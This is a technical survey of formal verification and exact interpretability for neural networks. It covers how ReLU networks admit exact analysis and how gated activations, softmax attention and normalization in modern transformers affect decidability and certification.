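# Exact verification and exact interpretability of neural networks beyond ReLU

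## From ReLU networks to today's transformers

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights, which a computer sets by training on data. The trained network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps, so in principle one can prove theorems about it, as one can about a program. Two lines of research try to do this. Neural network verification checks whether a property holds for every input in a given set, for instance whether a classifier keeps its answer under every small change to a photograph. Exact interpretability rewrites a network's computation as parts that a person can read and that together reproduce the output exactly.

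Researchers in verification and interpretability developed much of their exact methodology on networks whose only nonlinear operation is ReLU, a function with two straight pieces. Most of today's language models don't use ReLU. They multiply together quantities that each depend on the input, take exponentials and divide by square roots. How much of the exact methodology still works depends on which of these operations a network contains and on what "exact" means.

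### Neurons, layers and ReLU

In the lecture notes of Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a layer takes a vector x, multiplies it by a weight matrix A, adds a bias vector b and applies an activation function f:

y = f(Ax + b)

Each component of y is the output of one neuron, which applies f to a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A network chains such layers, so each layer's output is the next layer's input. The activation function has to be nonlinear somewhere, because otherwise any number of layers would reduce to one matrix and one constant vector.

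The rectified linear unit is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), and a ReLU network uses no other activation except the identity. Such a network is piecewise linear: it consists of finitely many pieces, and on each piece it is linear plus a constant. Bollig gives a small example with three hidden neurons that computes the larger of two numbers:

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms add up to x₂, and the first adds x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is larger. Bollig keeps the structure but changes the weights to values such as 0.33 and −1.03. The new network returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). It is much harder to tell what this network computes, but it looks like an imperfect maximum that training might produce. Both networks come up again later.

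### Curved activations and gates

GELU, the Gaussian error linear unit, replaces the corner of ReLU with a smooth bend:

GELU(x) = x·Φ(x) = (x/2)·(1 + erf(x/√2))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and erf is the error function, an integral with no elementary formula. Many implementations use an approximation instead:

GELU(x) ≈ (x/2)·(1 + tanh(√(2/π)·(x + 0.044715x³)))

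The two versions are close but not equal, so a proof must be about the one the model runs. Swish has a simpler formula, Swish(x) = x·σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid. Far from zero, GELU and Swish behave like ReLU, but for moderately negative inputs their outputs dip slightly below zero.

The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, represents a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with one vector for each. It alternates attention layers, which combine the vectors of different tokens, with feed-forward layers, which treat each vector separately. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed gated feed-forward layers. A gated layer computes two linear maps of the input, applies an activation to one of them and multiplies the results component by component (⊗):

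SwiGLU(x) = Swish(Wx) ⊗ (Vx)

A third matrix maps the product back to the original size. Replacing Swish with ReLU gives ReGLU, and replacing it with GELU gives GEGLU. Removing the activation gives a bilinear layer, (Wx) ⊗ (Vx), so called because it is linear in Wx and in Vx separately. Gated layers can grow faster than a ReLU layer without gating, which grows at most linearly. When Wx is large and positive, Swish(Wx) is nearly Wx, so SwiGLU grows like the square of its input.

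Designers moved from ReLU to gated layers because gated layers gave better results, and the curve of the activation function seems to have mattered little. Shazeer trained the same transformer to fill in missing stretches of text with eight kinds of feed-forward layer. The gated versions had 2,048 hidden units and the others 3,072, which kept the number of parameters equal. On held-out text, ReLU reached a log-perplexity of 1.677 (lower is better), plain GELU 1.679 and plain Swish 1.683, so a curved activation alone gave no improvement. SwiGLU reached 1.636, GEGLU 1.633, ReGLU 1.645 and the bilinear layer 1.648. The last two use no exponential or error function, yet they achieved roughly three quarters of SwiGLU's gain over ReLU. The remaining 0.009 between ReGLU and SwiGLU is about the size of the variation between repeated shorter runs, 0.003 to 0.010. Shazeer offered no explanation for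 the results. They come from one fairly small model in 2020 and do not show what would happen at today's scale.

Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) have since offered a partial explanation in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*. They studied the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how a very wide network's outputs change together during training. Its condition number κ is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. In the worst case, each training step multiplies the loss by 1 − 1/κ, so a small κ means fast training. For two-layer networks with n random Gaussian inputs of dimension d, they proved that κ scales as n/d with ReLU and as n/d² with ReGLU. In their experiments, which included GPT-2, the gap between training error and test error stayed about the same, so the gate mainly speeds up training. The theorem compares ReLU with ReGLU, so here too the benefit comes from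 the multiplication.

### Attention and normalization

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, writes out the computation of one head in full. Leaving out bias terms, the head turns each token vector zⱼ into a query qⱼ = W_Q zⱼ, a key kⱼ = W_K zⱼ and a value vⱼ = W_V zⱼ. For the token at position i it then computes

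- scores sⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key;
- weights aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sₗ), which is the softmax function;
- the output Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, which a further matrix maps back to the size of a token vector.

The score measures how well the key at position j matches the query at position i. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values. In a language model, j runs only over positions up to i. Attention twice multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, first a query by a key and then a weight by a value.

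Normalization layers keep the vectors at a steady size. The older form, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the components and divides by their standard deviation:

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊗ (x − mean(x)) / √(var(x) + ε) + b

The gain g and bias b come from training, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm drops the mean and the bias:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊗ x / √(mean(x²) + ε)

In the common arrangement, each attention or feed-forward layer takes a normalized copy of the token vectors as input, and the model adds the layer's output to the original vectors.

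The table below sorts these components by type of function. A polynomial uses only addition and multiplication, while an algebraic function may also use division and roots.

| Component | Core operation | Type |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | piecewise linear |
| Squared ReLU | max(0, x)² | piecewise polynomial |
| Bilinear layer | (Wx) ⊗ (Vx) | polynomial |
| ReGLU | ReLU(Wx) ⊗ (Vx) | piecewise polynomial |
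| GELU | x·Φ(x) | error function |
| GELU, tanh version | tanh of a cubic | exponential |
| Swish, SwiGLU | x·σ(x), and its product with Vx | exponential |
| Attention scores | qᵢ·kⱼ / √d_k | polynomial |
| Softmax | ratio of exponentials | exponential |
| LayerNorm, RMSNorm | division by a square root | algebraic |

Going back to ReLU in the feed-forward layers would not make a transformer piecewise linear, because the attention scores, the softmax and the normalization are not piecewise linear.

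### What current open-weight models use

SwiGLU and RMSNorm are now the usual pair in open-weight models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. All six use SwiGLU and a grouped variant of RMSNorm, which the team calls the default normalization in a range of frontier models. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek uses RMSNorm and SwiGLU even in the image encoder, to bring it closer to language-model design. Some models still use GELU. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, lists SwiGLU for Meta's Llama 3 and an approximate GELU for Google's Gemma 3.

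Some models alter SwiGLU to limit its growth. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Each of its feed-forward layers contains many parallel networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Its developers traced sudden jumps in the training loss to extreme values in these layers, so they clamped the linear factor of SwiGLU to between −10 and 10 and capped the gate at 10. These limits keep the product's magnitude from exceeding 100, but they also add corners to a function that was smooth.

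Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, replaces SwiGLU with an activation called SiTU-GLU. According to arxiviq's *Kimi K3*, SiTU stands for Sigmoid Tanh Unit, and the function limits large values while behaving like SwiGLU on ordinary positive ones. The model's configuration file, quoted in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, sets the function's two constants to 4 and 25. Sigmoid and tanh are both defined using the exponential function, so SiTU-GLU belongs with SwiGLU in the table.

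NVIDIA's Nemotron models are the clearest exception. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses squared ReLU in its expert layers and RMSNorm for normalization. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) scales that architecture up to 120 billion parameters, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends it to 550 billion, and the models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) start from Nemotron 3 weights, so the whole line very probably uses squared ReLU. Experts with squared ReLU contain no exponential, although the Nano router applies a sigmoid. NVIDIA's use of squared ReLU may not last. *Training nGPT* (2026) adopted it from Nemotron 3 for comparability, then tested it against SwiGLU in models of up to 30 billion parameters. SwiGLU came out ahead by 15–20%, its lead grew with the computing budget, and the paper recommends it as the baseline.

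Ordinary softmax attention is becoming rarer too. Most sequence layers in Nemotron 3 Super are Mamba-2 blocks, which carry a fixed-size state along the text, with a limited number of attention layers in between. In Kimi K3, 69 of 93 layers use Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention. For the newer K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on November 4, 2026, Moonshot changed the other 24 to sparse attention, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Sparse attention and expert routing both keep the few highest-scoring items and discard the rest. A tiny change in the input can swap one item for another, and the output may then jump. None of the functions in the table has such jumps.

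### What a proof has to deliver

For most tasks, nobody can mathematically define a correct answer. Bollig observes that if we could define which pictures show a dog, we would probably not need the network. Verification therefore checks narrower properties that can be defined mathematically. The standard one is robustness, which means that the answer stays the same for all inputs within a fixed distance ε of a given input. These inputs form a perturbation ball, which is a box if distance means the largest change in any one coordinate.

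On the ball of radius 0.5 around the point (0.5, 0.5), where both inputs range from 0 to 1, the maximum output of Bollig's maximum network is 1, so the output always stays below 1.5. A quick method bounds each term separately. ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1, ReLU(x₂) is at most 1, and ReLU(−x₂) is 0, so the output is at most 2. This bound is a certificate, a statement proved for every input in the set. It is correct but too loose to show that the output stays below 1.5, because the method ignores that the first two terms cannot both reach 1 at the same input. Splitting the box along the line x₁ = x₂ fixes this, because the output is x₁ on one side and x₂ on the other, and neither exceeds 1.

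A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides whether each property is true or false. The quick method is sound but incomplete, while a method that keeps splitting until every piece is linear is both sound and complete, at least for ReLU networks and ignoring rounding. Whether any complete method can exist for networks with exponentials is a separate question. Ataei calls the distance between a certificate and the true worst case its gap. The gap matters because a proof can fail due to a loose bound or a fragile network, and we can't tell which from the bound alone. Losing completeness leaves more properties undecided, but losing soundness is worse because the verdicts then prove nothing.

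In interpretability, an exact decomposition rewrites a network or layer into parts that reproduce its output with no error over a stated set of inputs. The size of that set varies widely between methods, and the smallest is a single input. For example, Swish(2) equals 2 × 0.881, so the linear map "multiply by 0.881" is exact at 2. At 3 it gives 2.64, where Swish gives 2.86. Golden built such maps for entire language models by freezing their nonlinear factors at the values they take on one text. The maps reproduced the output with a relative error of about one in a million, but only for that text.

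A decomposition can also be exact over a region. Working through the weights of Bollig's second network shows that wherever x₂ is at least as large as x₁ and neither is negative, its output is exactly

0.9972x₂ − 0.0048x₁ + 0.07

This covers infinitely many inputs, and it is also easy to read as "the network returns x₂ with small errors". A network with thousands of inputs yields equally exact formulas, but no one could understand them. The widest scope is all inputs, as with the identity for max(x₁, x₂) and the expansion of a bilinear layer into products of pairs of inputs with fixed coefficients.

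Whether a verifier can use a decomposition depends on its scope. A line of arithmetic on the regional formula certifies that the second network's output is within 0.07 of the true maximum whenever 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ 10. Golden's maps provide no such certificate, because equality at one point doesn't bound the network's output at other points.

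## Why ReLU networks can be solved exactly

A ReLU neuron is on when its input is positive and off when its input is negative. (At zero, either choice gives the same output.) An input's activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on and which are off for that input. For a fixed pattern, each neuron outputs either its input or zero, so the whole network is a single linear map plus a constant.

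### Activation patterns and linear regions

For a network with two hidden layers, the collapsed map is

y = A₃D₂(A₂D₁(A₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

The A's are weight matrices and the b's are bias vectors. D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The D's depend on x, and this is the network's only nonlinearity. They are the same for all inputs that turn on the same neurons, so for those inputs, multiplying everything out leaves a single matrix and a single constant vector.

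The inputs that share a pattern also form a convex polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, which is called a linear region of the network. Each first-layer neuron contributes one linear inequality, which fixes the side of zero its input lies on. Where these inequalities hold, the inputs to the second layer are linear functions of x plus a constant, so the second-layer neurons contribute linear inequalities as well, and so on through the network. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves this for every piecewise linear activation and shows that if each of N hidden neurons has k pieces, there are at most kᴺ patterns, and 2N inequalities describe each region. For ReLU, there are at most 2ᴺ patterns, and one inequality per neuron is enough.

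A network with one input and three neurons is small enough to solve by hand:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), for −2 ≤ x ≤ 2

| Inputs | Neurons that are on | f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 ≤ x ≤ −1 | none | 0 |
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | first | x + 1 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | first and second | 1 − x |
| 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | all three | 0 |

Three neurons allow eight on/off patterns, but only four occur. The third neuron, for example, can't be on while the second is off, because x would have to be both above 1 and below 0. On each piece f is a straight line, so its maximum lies at an end of the piece. Checking the five endpoints gives an exact maximum of 1, at x = 0. With many inputs, a linear program finds the maximum on each piece. It maximizes a linear function subject to linear inequalities, which computers can do efficiently.

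Interval arithmetic, a quick method that bounds each term separately, gives a much looser bound here. The first term is at most 3, the second at most 0 and the third at most 1, so the upper bound is 4. The sum never reaches 4 because the first and third terms reach their maxima only at x = 2, where the second term is −4.

### Splitting into cases

To check whether f always stays below 1.5, one could solve a linear program for every pattern, but a network with n neurons may need 2ⁿ of them. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of that work by extending the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs. The extended algorithm searches for an input that violates the property and splits into cases only when it has to. It represents each neuron by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU relation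 before correcting them.

They demonstrate the algorithm on a tiny network that adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), looking for an x between 0 and 1 whose output is at least 0.5. All variables start at 0. The algorithm raises the output to 0.5 and, to keep the sum right, raises the first neuron's output to 0.5 as well. That neuron's input is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so the algorithm raises the input to 0.5 too. This forces x = 0.5 and gives the second neuron an input of −0.5 and an output of 0. Every constraint now holds, and the algorithm didn't have to split the problem into cases. If it has repaired the same neuron five times, it does split, examining one case where the neuron is on and another where it is off. Each assumption narrows the ranges of other neurons. Often, after splits on about 10% of the neurons, the ranges alone determined the state of all the rest.

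The test case was ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. It uses 45 networks, each with 5 inputs and 300 ReLU neurons. These networks replaced a lookup table of more than 2 GB with less than 3 MB of weights. On eight simple queries, two general-purpose solvers solved none within four hours, two others solved two each, and the linear programming solver Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds per query.

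Realistic properties took far longer. One was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks, using 1.5 million splits and about four and a half days of computation, and ran out of time on the other four. For another property, it found an input on which a network contradicted the lookup table. Splits for the threshold property were nested about 47 deep, out of a possible 300, so even the slow proofs skipped most of the possible patterns.

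### Mixed-integer programming

One can also hand the choice between on and off to a solver that handles whole-number variables. Suppose we already know that a neuron's input z lies between ℓ and u. If ℓ ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the neuron is stable: its state is certain and its output is an ordinary linear expression. If ℓ < 0 < u, its state is undecided, and it gets one binary variable a, which is 0 or 1. Four inequalities then tie its output y to its input:

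- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − ℓ(1 − a)

When a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y = z, and the first then makes z non-negative. When a = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second then makes z non-positive. So the inequalities hold for exactly the pairs (z, y) with y = ReLU(z). In the example, the middle neuron has ℓ = −2 and u = 2, so its last two inequalities are y ≤ 2a and y ≤ x + 2(1 − a).

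All three neurons of f are undecided, so the problem has three binary variables, and a mixed-integer solver returns the exact maximum of 1. Tighter ranges leave fewer neurons undecided and so reduce the number of binary variables, which is why verifiers do much of their work on bounds before starting any exact search.

### Branch and bound

If we let a take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, and the four inequalities reduce to

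max(0, z) ≤ y ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

The pairs (z, y) that satisfy these constraints form a triangle containing the graph of ReLU. The triangle is a relaxation, meaning a simpler set that contains the true function. For f, the three triangles together give an upper bound of 2, which is better than 4 but still too loose to prove that f stays below 1.5.

Branch and bound closes the gap by splitting the problem and bounding each part again. In this example, we split the middle neuron at its corner, x = 0. For x ≤ 0, the second and third neurons are both off, and the triangle for the first gives f(x) ≤ (x + 2)/2, which is at most 1. For x ≥ 0, the first two are on, and the triangle for the third gives f(x) ≤ 1 − x/2, which is also at most 1. Since f(0) = 1, one split is enough to prove that the maximum is exactly 1, even though the function has four pieces and we never split the other two neurons.

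Splitting a neuron's input range at zero removes all of its relaxation error, because ReLU is linear on each side of zero. Each branch needs at most one split per neuron, and the bound is exact after the last split. Splitting is therefore complete for ReLU networks, whereas each split on a curved activation only reduces the error.

Fast verifiers usually use linear bound propagation instead of solving a linear program for every branch. This method carries linear upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer. The best-known version is CROWN. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes how it treats each kind of neuron. Stable neurons keep their exact line. For an undecided neuron, the upper bound is the top edge of the triangle, and the lower bound can be any line αz with α between 0 and 1. CROWN picks α by a rule of thumb,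 while α-CROWN searches for the values that give the tightest final bound. All the error therefore comes from undecided neurons, which are the ones branch and bound can split.

Relaxing each neuron separately cannot give a tighter bound for f than 2 on the full range, because it does not account for all three neurons depending on the same x. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, added bounds that tie several neurons together, but only for a few neurons because such bounds take a lot of computation. With these bounds, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more queries than before on networks that classify handwritten digits.

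### Exact reachable sets

Some verifiers compute every output the network can produce. They store the current set of values as a star set, which is a polytope and an affine map applied to it. A linear layer changes only the map. An undecided ReLU neuron splits the set at z = 0, and its output is set to 0 on the half where z is negative. For f, the four pieces produce the outputs 0, [0, 1], [0, 1] and 0, so the reachable set is exactly [0, 1].

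The same method also works backwards, from outputs to inputs. For the property "f stays below 0.5", it returns every input that violates the property, here −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.5, whereas the other methods stop at a single counterexample. However, each undecided neuron can double the number of sets, so the verifier NNV tries coarser sets first and computes the exact ones only if the coarser sets fail to settle the property.

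### Reading a network region by region

The map inside a region also explains what the network does there. In a credit-scoring network, for example, the map's coefficients would show how much each input raises or lowers the score. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* builds on the fact that this explanation is exact and is the same for every input in the region. Inequalities mark where it stops being valid. For f, the statement "the output falls by as much as x rises" is true only for x from 0 to 1.

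In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black and colleagues applied the idea to a standing problem in interpretability. Researchers had hoped to assign a meaning to each neuron, or to each direction in the space of a layer's values, but many neurons and directions are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Black and colleagues proposed polytopes as the basic units and groups of polytopes as the larger ones. They derived three predictions:

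- A polysemantic direction passes through several groups of polytopes, each with a single meaning.
- Boundaries between polytopes reflect boundaries between meanings, which one can examine by counting the polytopes on the way from one image's activations to another's.
- Polytopes determine how far a direction keeps its meaning. Scaling up a vector eventually carries it across a boundary, and beyond that the later layers apply a different map.

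The third prediction matters for experiments that add a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour, because a large enough push moves the activations out of the region where researchers studied that direction. The paper also shows clusters of text from GPT-2 Small, but that model uses GELU, softmax and LayerNorm, so it has no exact polytopes. For such models, the polytope lens is an analogy.

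### Limits that hold for ReLU itself

Exact doesn't mean fast. Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether some input violates a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Checking a proposed violation is easy, since one only has to run the network. Finding one can be as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for a set of variables so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace a negated variable x with 1 − x. One neuron then evaluates a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃:

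1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The result is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if none is. The n clause results add up to n only if every clause holds. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero rules out values between 0 and 1, because on that range the expression is zero only at the two ends. (The expression printed in *Reluplex* for this step also allows x = 0.5, but the theorem still holds with the expression used here.) A verifier that always worked quickly would therefore always solve 3-SAT quickly, which no known algorithm does.

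The number of regions is also a problem. The bound of 2ᴺ for an ACAS Xu network is about 10⁹⁰. The true number is smaller because the input space has only five dimensions, and the 50 neurons in the first layer can cut it into at most 2,369,936 regions. Five more layers then subdivide these regions. For images, which have thousands of inputs, this geometric limit hardly lowers the bound.

The regions are too numerous and too small for interpretability. Two photographs of interest may not share a region, although *Exact and Consistent Interpretation* points out that some inputs must, since there are finitely many activation patterns and no limit on the number of inputs. A change to the input that flips a single neuron moves it to a new region with a new explanation, and for a large image classifier that explanation has about 150,000 coefficients per class.

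Activation patterns also depend on how a network represents its function. The function f is 0 on both outer pieces, but no neuron is on in one and all three are on in the other. Bollig's exact maximum network contains ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), which always equals x₂, so two neurons switch at x₂ = 0 although the output has no bend there. Relusplitter, a method by Li and Nguyen, deliberately rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more undecided neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. A boundary between activation patterns is therefore only weak evidence of a meaningful change there.

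### How far the tools get in practice

The best evidence on current tools comes from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition that runs verifiers on the same problems with a time limit for each. The 2025 edition ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks. ReLU is the only nonlinearity in 14 of these benchmarks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Two more combine ReLU with max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, so they are still piecewise linear.

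The 2026 edition, which ended in Lisbon in July, grew to 13 ranked tools and 30 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors, won again. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track, by proof or counterexample. On the same 14 pure-ReLU benchmarks, it settled 2,469 of 2,562, or 96%. The rest of the main track includes sigmoids, trigonometric functions and two small vision transformers.

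| Benchmark (2026) | Parameters per network | Problems | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 89% |
| CORA | 0.6 and 1.1 million | 180 | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Challenging Certified Training | not listed | 60 | 63% |

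Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds each, including the property that had taken Reluplex days. Hardware explains part of the progress, but splitting is still essential. The organizers' baseline tool, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. In the main track, it found almost as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN (1,007 compared with 1,182) but far fewer proofs (544 compared with 1,982). SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, which may explain some of the difference.

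VGG16, an image classifier with ReLU and max pooling, is the largest network in the competition. Its 18 properties range from changes to a single pixel to small changes to all 150,528 pixel values at once. α,β-CROWN proved all of them, and three other tools proved 15 or 16. Yet α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of 60 problems on much smaller classifiers in the Challenging Certified Training benchmark. The benchmark's designer deliberately picked hard cases, including some that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. Size alone is evidently a poor guide to difficulty, which depends on how many neurons the allowed changes leave undecided and how loose the bounds on those neurons are. Changing one pixel, for example, leaves most of a large network's neurons stable.

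The safeNLP benchmark comes closest to language models. One of its tasks is to recognize when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model turns each sentence into a vector, and a ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the vector. The verifier examines only this small network, on boxes of vectors that contain reworded versions of a sentence. The best tools proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and refuted the other 662. The proofs don't cover rewordings whose vectors fall outside the boxes.

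SAT ReLU is a test based on the hardness argument. Its 100 networks encode random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, so the right answers are known in advance. Four tools solved all 100, which shows that typical problems can be much easier than the worst case. SuperSimple got 14 wrong. Over the whole main track, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, one for α,β-CROWN and none for Vibecheck, which came second. Vibecheck's developers had Anthropic's Claude Code write it over two months. A program can give a wrong verdict even when the method it implements is sound and complete, and the organizers eventually want to require verifiers to supply a proof with every claim that a property holds.

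## Whether exact answers exist in real and in machine arithmetic

Splitting is complete for ReLU networks but never removes all the error from a curved activation, so a complete verifier for networks with curved activations needs another method. One option is to write the whole verification question as a formula about real numbers and give it to an algorithm that decides whether such formulas are true. Whether such an algorithm exists depends on the operations in the formula.

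### Which arithmetic each component needs

A class of questions is decidable if some algorithm answers every one of them correctly in finite time. Verification questions about a ReLU network can be written using only addition, multiplication by fixed numbers, comparisons and logical connectives such as "and" and "or". Formulas of this kind belong to linear real arithmetic, which is decidable. Bollig proves this with automata that read real numbers as infinite strings of digits. For each formula, the algorithm builds an automaton that accepts exactly the strings that make the formula true, then checks whether it accepts any string.

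Bilinear layers, ReGLU, squared ReLU and attention scores multiply quantities that both depend on the input, so they need polynomial real arithmetic. Normalization fits in as well, because one can restate roots and divisions as products. If m is the mean square of a vector, the RMSNorm output y = x/√(m + ε) (leaving out the gain) is the same as

s > 0,  s·s = m + ε,  y·s = x

Tarski proved that polynomial real arithmetic is decidable, so a transformer with bilinear layers, RMSNorm and no softmax would have a complete verifier in principle. Verification questions can be written as formulas that only state that certain numbers exist. Deciding even these formulas is NP-hard, though possible with a polynomial amount of memory, according to *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (Hankala, Hannula and colleagues, 2023). The known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case, and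 one layer of a language model already adds thousands of variables.

Swish, tanh and softmax need the exponential function. The sigmoid y = σ(x), for instance, satisfies y·(1 + eˣ) = eˣ, and each softmax weight satisfies a similar equation. Tarski asked in the 1950s whether real arithmetic stays decidable when one adds the exponential, and the question is still open. The tanh version of GELU falls under the same question, since programs store its constant √(2/π) as an ordinary decimal. Exact GELU doesn't clearly fall under it, because exponentials can't simply replace its error function, and the theorems about the exponential don't cover that function.

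Adding the sine function to real arithmetic makes it undecidable. The zeros of sine are the integer multiples of π, so formulas with sines can describe the integers, and no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has an integer solution. Many transformers use sines to encode positions, but they apply sine only to position numbers, so the resulting values are constants for a text of fixed length.

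| Components | Arithmetic needed | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, max pooling | linear | yes |
| Bilinear layer, ReGLU, squared ReLU, attention scores, LayerNorm, RMSNorm | polynomial | yes, but very slow |
| Swish, SwiGLU, GELU (tanh version), softmax | polynomial and exponential | open |
| GELU (exact version) | polynomial and error function | not covered by the results on the exponential |
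| Sine of an unrestricted input | polynomial and sine | no |

Hankala and colleagues found that the difficulty of training depends on the activation function in much the same way. They studied whether any weights bring a network's error below a threshold. Even for a ReLU network, this question involves polynomial constraints, whereas verification involves only linear ones, because the unknown weights multiply each other. With sigmoids, the constraints also include the exponential function, and with sines the question is undecidable.

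### Tarski's problem and sigmoid networks

*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that verifying networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1) is decidable if and only if real arithmetic with the exponential is. So, at least for this set of activations, any limits on how networks use the exponential do not make verifying them easier than Tarski's problem.

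One direction is a translation. Their example is a network with three inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

y = 4σ(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₃))

The question is whether y can lie between 1 and 2. It can, since three equal inputs give exactly 2. Replacing the sigmoid with its equation turns the question into a formula with exponentials, so an algorithm for Tarski's problem would also answer questions about networks. This reduction does not require NLReLU.

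The other direction builds arithmetic out of activation functions. A verification question can require some number a to satisfy σ(a) = x, which gives access to the inverse of the sigmoid, and likewise for tanh. For x between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x

because all the terms in ln(1 − x) and ln(1 + x) cancel. For x above 1, NLReLU(x − 1) is already ln x. Logarithms then give multiplication, through ln(ab) = ln a + ln b and some bookkeeping for signs. Together they define the function exp(1/(1 + x²)), and the logicians Macintyre and Wilkie had proved that an algorithm for real arithmetic with this one function would solve Tarski's problem. A complete verifier for these networks would therefore solve it too.

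NLReLU is rare in practice, and Isac and colleagues hoped to remove it. A short argument does so for gated layers. If a is constrained so that Swish(a) = u, where u is non-negative, then a SwiGLU unit with a in the gate and v in the linear factor outputs u·v. Multiplication makes it possible to recover σ(a) from Swish(a) = a·σ(a), and then eᵃ from eᵃ = σ(a)/(1 − σ(a)). Complete verification of SwiGLU networks on unrestricted inputs is therefore exactly as hard as Tarski's problem.

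Whether verification of such networks is decidable is an open problem, but there is some reason to expect that it is. Logicians have shown that real arithmetic with the exponential is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true, and *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) applied this result to sigmoid networks. The conjecture states that if none of n numbers is a sum of rational multiples of the others, then among those numbers and their exponentials there are always n that are not related by any polynomial equation with rational coefficients. Roughly, the only exact equations that exponentials satisfy are those that follow from the rules of algebra.

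Ivanov and colleagues also proved an unconditional result for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer. In these networks the inputs occur only inside exponentials, so treating the exponentials as variables gives polynomials. This doesn't work with a second hidden layer, which puts sigmoids inside the exponents. The theorem's conditions, which they describe as mild, require e raised to each hidden bias to be rational. But eᵇ is irrational for every nonzero rational b, so the theorem doesn't cover a network with an ordinary decimal such as 0.07 as a hidden bias.

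### What a small tolerance restores

Deciding whether a network's output ever exceeds c is difficult only when the maximum output equals c exactly, at least when the inputs come from a bounded box. One search can try more and more rational inputs while another cuts the box into smaller and smaller pieces and computes an upper bound on each. The first eventually finds a violation if the maximum is above c, and the second eventually proves that there is none if the maximum is below c. If the maximum equals c, both searches may run forever.

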